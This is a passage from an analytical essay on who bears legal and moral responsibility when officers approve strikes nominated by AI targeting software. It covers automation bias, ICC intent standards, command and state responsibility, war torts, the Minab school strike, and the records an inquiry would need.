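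The UN talks have a similar gap. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under the draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The word "should" makes this a recommendation, and the draft lists it among measures that go beyond states' legal obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to the group, Stop Killer Robots asked for the deletion of the wording that separates these measures from legal duties. The draft also covers only autonomous weapons, not decision support.

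This focus leaves out risks that the two kinds of system share. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before an autonomous weapon strikes it. The ICRC wants to limit such weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because the status of these objects is much less likely to change. An outdated entry for the bus on a target list creates the same danger, but the proposed limit would not apply to an officer who used that list to approve the strike.

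Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts in September to keep the draft's references to preventing and mitigating bias. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs (United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Türkiye held that the text's references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards, according to another United Nations transcript.

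The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that by 3.30 a.m., after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" in the proposal and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared. The convention works by consensus, so the 98 states that the campaign counted as supporting or open to binding rules could not outvote the opponents. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

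The experts will instead work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and JURIST reports that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty on military AI that also covers decision support and requires users to be able to assess whether a system's conclusions are true. Failing that, they suggest that states write this requirement into their own military manuals, which does not require Russian or American consent.

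## Who answers for a wrong strike that a person approved

Suppose the software nominates the baker's white van as a rocket carrier. A captain has 60 nominations to review by evening, because a colonel wants that many targets. A staff office at headquarters wrote the checklist, which requires the captain to confirm the van's location and look for protected buildings nearby. The captain does this in about a minute, never opens the video that shows the bread trays, and approves the strike. The strike kills the baker. Several people and institutions helped to cause this death, and possibly none of them committed a crime.

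### The captain

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind (the "mental element") as well as a harmful act. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), this normally means intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, and they know a fact if they are aware of it. For the crime of attacking civilians, the attacker must also have meant to target civilians.

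The captain meant to destroy a rocket carrier. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, concludes that such a mistake will usually defeat the charge, because a captain who sincerely trusted the software lacked the required intent. The belief must be honest but does not have to be reasonable, although judges may take a wildly unreasonable belief as a sign that the captain is lying. Coco writes about autonomous weapons but includes arrangements in which a person must approve each attack, so the analysis applies to the captain.

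A charge of causing excessive civilian harm would be no easier to prove. Suppose the van had carried rockets, but the software had failed to detect a queue of customers beside it. Under the ICC's rules, the attacker must personally have judged the expected harm excessive, and a captain who did not know about the customers would not have made that judgment.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough to convict. A reckless person sees that a harmful result is possible and accepts the risk. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I counts this as "wilfully" attacking civilians, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view in the Galić case. But in 2009 ICC judges held, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, that the court's statute requires the person to be almost certain that the harm will result. National laws vary. The table shows how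 much the outcome depends on the standard.

| What the captain was thinking | Guilty if the law requires intent and knowledge? | If recklessness is enough? | If negligence is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was a rocket carrier, and the possibility of error never came to mind | No | No | Yes, if a reasonable officer would have checked |
| It could well be a civilian's van, but the strike should go ahead | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
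| It was very probably a civilian's van, and it was better not to open the video and find out | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| It was a baker's van, because the trays were visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lawyers call the third state of mind wilful blindness. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed that the ICC treat it as knowledge. Coco notes that no ICC judgment has done so, and that even if one did, the intent to attack civilians might still be missing.

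Automation bias tends to put the captain in the first row. Because of it, the captain can miss both that the van is a baker's and that the software might be wrong. If the captain does not see that second risk, even a recklessness standard does not apply. There is good reason to treat people who knowingly take a risk more harshly than people who overlook it. But this also means that an army makes its officers harder to convict when it trains them to trust the software.

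Suppose the captain had learned in training that one nomination in ten is wrong. Over 60 approvals, the chance of at least one mistake is 99.8 per cent, but the chance for any particular van is only 10 per cent. A prosecutor who charges the captain over this one strike is therefore far from showing that the captain was nearly certain it was a mistake. Recklessness fits better, but knowing that a source sometimes errs can't be enough to prove it, since every source sometimes errs. The captain's failure to check the video, which took only one click, would matter more. The training also does not prove that the captain had the risk in mind months later.

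Negligence is the only standard in the table that covers a captain who never thought about the risk. A negligent person takes an unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a war crime based on negligence, or even one with no mental element, with lighter sentences than those for deliberate attacks. Some military law already punishes certain kinds of negligence. An American officer, for example, can be court-martialed for negligent dereliction of duty.

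But a reasonable captain with the same list and checklist might have done the same thing. Punishing officers for wrong approvals but never for wrong rejections would also give them a reason to reject sound nominations. Skitka's and Mosier's experiments gave mixed evidence on whether accountability makes people more careful with automation.

### The colonel

Military commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under the ICC statute, they are responsible if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes, or were about to, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so this rule looks like a promising way to hold the colonel responsible.

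Command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime. If the captain lacked the mental element, Coco doubts that there was a crime for the colonel to prevent. The more sincerely the captain trusted the software, the harder it would be to hold the colonel responsible. The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that "crime" here should mean a prohibited act, whether or not the person or machine that carried it out was culpable. Coco finds this somewhat appealing but sees no support for it yet in court decisions or state practice.

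A prosecutor could also charge the colonel directly, for ordering the attacks. The prosecutor would have to prove the colonel's own state of mind, but the colonel sees all 60 nominations, while the captain sees them one at a time. A colonel who knows that one in ten is wrong, and orders attacks on all of them after one-minute checks, can be almost certain that some will hit civilians. Judges would have to decide whether this counts as knowledge when the colonel doesn't know which attacks will kill civilians. If it does, the colonel faces a greater risk of conviction than the captain. Otherwise, a commander can set up a process that is almost certain to kill civilians and avoid liability because each death was individually unlikely.

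### The staff office and the company

The staff office settled the checklist months earlier, without seeing the van. It could have required the captain to open the video, and a captain who had watched it would have found it hard to approve the strike honestly. But writing a poor checklist is rarely a crime, and the people who wrote this one may have lacked the staff to do better or may have moved to other posts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes an American programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Some of these officials may be defending their own work,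 and nobody can know how many civilians would have been harmed had the programme continued. Even if the officials are right, the law of war crimes provides little basis for holding anyone responsible for closing such a programme.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon name a specific person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. They also want a human operator to review each such target carefully at every stage. Naming someone would at least prevent everyone from blaming someone else. But the proposal's effect depends on who is named. If it is the captain, the colonel and the staff office can keep the quota and the checklist while the captain carries the risk. Naming someone with the power to change both would make more sense.

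The company that made the software is even further from the strike. A programmer who deliberately wrote in unlawful targeting criteria could be guilty of a war crime, but selling a flawed product is very different. Civil claims also face obstacles. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over defective designs. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not.

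The last condition could matter for targeting software. Suppose a company knew that its program never checked the age of a record, but the army's staff assumed that it did. The company would have a weaker defence if it had kept quiet than if it had put the limitation in the manual. This resembles the reported misunderstanding before the Minab strike, although it is not known what Palantir had told the Pentagon about checks for outdated records. Foreign victims of combat would still face other barriers in an American court, including the secrecy of the evidence.

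### The state

A state can be responsible for the baker's death even if no individual is guilty of anything. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state at war answers for all acts by members of its armed forces. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rule that a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The captain, the colonel and the staff office all act for the state, so the baker's family would not have to work out which of them was most at fault.

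Someone would still have to show a breach, in this case the failure to do everything feasible to verify the target, since opening the video was feasible. If the captain had made every feasible check and the baker had died anyway, the attacking state would normally owe nothing. Even with a clear breach, the family usually has no international court to go to. Its own government would have to bring a claim, and the attacking state may refuse to take part.

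The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to address this. A tort is a civil wrong for which the person responsible pays compensation. In a 2016 article on autonomous weapons, Crootof argued that such weapons could do things that look like war crimes without anyone acting wilfully, and that states should therefore be liable for the resulting serious violations of the law of war. A 2022 article extended the idea to all weapons and to both lawful and unlawful attacks. The baker's family would have to prove that the strike killed him, but not what the captain was thinking or whether the check was adequate.

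This would compensate people who get nothing through criminal law, and it would give armies a financial reason to avoid mistakes. The strength of that reason depends on the amount. If a state paid 100,000 dollars for each death, 50 mistaken deaths would cost 5 million dollars, about the price of two or three Tomahawk missiles. A rich state could treat this as an ordinary expense of bombing. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those that carry out the most air strikes have the least reason to. Payment without an inquiry into fault could even make it easier for states to avoid explaining what went wrong.

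### Too little blame or too much

Well before armies had Lavender or Maven, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen, and it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible for those things.

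Robert Sparrow (2007) applied this to war in *Killer Robots*. He argued that a programmer who has warned the army of a weapon's limits is not to blame when the army accepts the risk, and that a commander cannot fairly answer for a choice the weapon made by itself. He also thought blaming the weapon was pointless, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for its deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

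Others deny that there is a gap, or that it matters as much as Sparrow thinks. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggest that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Somebody would then face the consequences, but volunteering for punishment does not make a person guilty. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) think it matters more whether the technology distributes risk fairly. People build bridges even though a well-built one can collapse in a freak storm without anyone being to blame. Daniel Tigard (2021) argues that ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with AI.

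In the baker's case, the moral gap looks small. The captain could have opened the video, the colonel could have asked for 20 targets, and the staff office could have written a better checklist. None of this required predicting what a learning machine would do. Each made a choice that contributed to the death, and each fairly bears some blame. The remaining gap is mainly legal, because each choice alone may not be bad enough for a criminal conviction. The gap would be larger if the captain had no evidence to check and no time to check, because the approval would then be little more than a formality.

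Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone raises the opposite worry, that the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, and Elish's argument draws on cases including the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The captain is an obvious candidate for such blame, because the approval is on record under the captain's name. O'Connor reports that former officials described AI-supported systems in the Iran war as having largely performed as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. This could easily become a criticism of the people at the screens, but Steven Feldstein, one of the former officials, instead criticises leaders who "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

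The two ideas are compatible because the responsibility gap concerns who deserves blame and the crumple zone concerns who receives it. If nobody clearly deserves blame, an institution may find it especially convenient to blame the captain.

Surveys offer some evidence of whom the public would blame. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on a representative sample of the American public, varying how much autonomy the machine had. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone operator less as the machine's autonomy increased, but their trust in its reliability hardly changed. In an earlier experiment, James Igoe Walsh (2015) found that when an autonomous weapon was involved, people still held political and military leaders responsible, but also held the weapon's designers and programmers responsible.

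These results are evidence against the simplest version of the crumple zone, in which people blame the operator as if the machine had made no difference. They do not rule out a milder version, in which blame falls by less than control does. For example, if the operator's share of control fell from 100 to 10 per cent and the public's blame fell from 80 to 60 on a scale of 100, blame would have declined, as Zwald and colleagues found, but far less than control. To test Elish's idea, researchers would need to compare the blame people assign with how much the operator could have done. A study of self-driving cars by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gives some reason to expect a mismatch. When a human driver and an automated system shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. These findings also concern public opinion, and members of the public don't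 decide who faces a court-martial.

### What followed Minab and earlier mistakes

After past mistakes, American authorities have usually published something and punished few people.

| Attack | Official account | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Censored report after about seven weeks | No court-martial. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the victims' families. |
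| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | CIA director's testimony after 11 weeks | The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. The United States paid 28 million dollars for the building and 4.5 million to the victims and their families. |
| Convoy in Uruzgan, 2010 | Findings after about three months | The American commander reprimanded four officers and admonished two. |
| Hospital in Kunduz, 2015 | Redacted report after about seven months | The military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime. |
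| Car in Kabul, 2021 | Summary after about two months | The Pentagon disciplined nobody. |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Unreleased in late November, after almost nine months | The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility. |

Captain Rogers later received a medal for his time commanding the Vincennes. This record does not fit a prediction that operators are punished harshly for a system's failures. Elish's idea better describes how people explain accidents, since official findings on the Vincennes and Uruzgan focused on the crews' mistakes. The cases are all American, and an AI system did not recommend the target in any of those before Minab.

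The military finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week of the Minab strike. In the third stage, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally review all the available intelligence. According to CNN's sources, cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, nobody had ordered that review by early July, which was unprecedented for such a prominent strike. Central Command had also restricted access to interviews with those involved, even though commanders still attacking Iran could have learned from them.

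CNN's sources gave two explanations. One said the review could not take place alongside a separate investigation by a general from outside Central Command. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when an assessment by the same agency contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director lost his job. The outside general submitted findings in April. In the version of the story carried by KEYT, an official told CNN that the inquiry took longer after that because it had to examine failures that went back years and involved "multiple layers of potential missteps". That is a plausible reason for a long inquiry, but it does not explain why commanders could not see the interviews.

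In June, senators tried to withhold Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). On 24 June, Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." The senators who demanded the findings in July also wanted a plan to prevent another such strike, Stewart and Ali reported. By October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

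The most serious formal finding has come from a UN fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). However, the attackers could have aimed at the building deliberately without knowing that it was a school, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

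*Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026) had already argued in March that criminal responsibility was possible. A failure to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thought this failure so obvious and its result so foreseeable that it would be hard to argue that the staff had not at least consciously accepted the risk. That goes too far on the evidence then available. A careful person would have foreseen the danger, but Coco's analysis depends on whether the staff themselves did, and those who trusted the database may not have. CNN's later report of bypassed warnings makes recklessness easier to argue, because it suggests that some commanders knew the intelligence was old. They could still say they did not know there was a school at the site. Neither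 the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so any trial would most likely have to take place in an American court.

### The records an inquiry would need

A captain's approval of a wrong strike does not show whether the captain trusted the software too much or simply did what a colonel demanded, since either would lead to the same approval. To tell which happened, investigators would need records that differ between the two cases.

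| Record | Suggests that the captain trusted the software too much | Suggests a bad order |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened for each nomination | The captain opens the video for nominations by human analysts but not for those by software | The captain opens it for neither |
| Colleagues' decisions | Others under the same orders caught similar mistakes | Almost everyone approved them |
| Alerts | The captain dismissed a warning that orders said to follow up | Staff had instructions to dismiss such warnings |
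| A prompt, confidential interview | The captain was sure that the van carried rockets | The captain had doubts but saw no point in raising them |

No single record would settle the matter. A captain may open a video without watching it, and people who misjudge evidence sometimes sincerely remember checking it. The comparison with colleagues is probably the most informative, but it requires the army to keep records of wrong nominations that reviewers rejected as well as those they approved. The inquiry would also need the software exactly as it was on the day of the strike, with its data and cut-off, since an update could remove the fault before anyone examines it.

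Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend logs that people can read and audit, including the "reasoning traces" that some AI models write before they answer. A trace could help establish what the captain was shown, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Bo notes that targeting platforms let planners choose which datasets to use and can flag old data. An inquiry should therefore record who chose those settings, who may be someone neither the captain nor the colonel has met. For Minab, it would also need to establish who could open the tool that held the analyst's 2019 note, who bypassed the warnings, and on whose authority.

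The simplest useful record may be the time the list arrived. If the captain received the 60 nominations eight hours before the deadline, that left eight minutes for each, and the colonel's quota does not explain why the captain did not open the video. If the list arrived an hour before, that left one minute for each, and the inquiry should start with the colonel.
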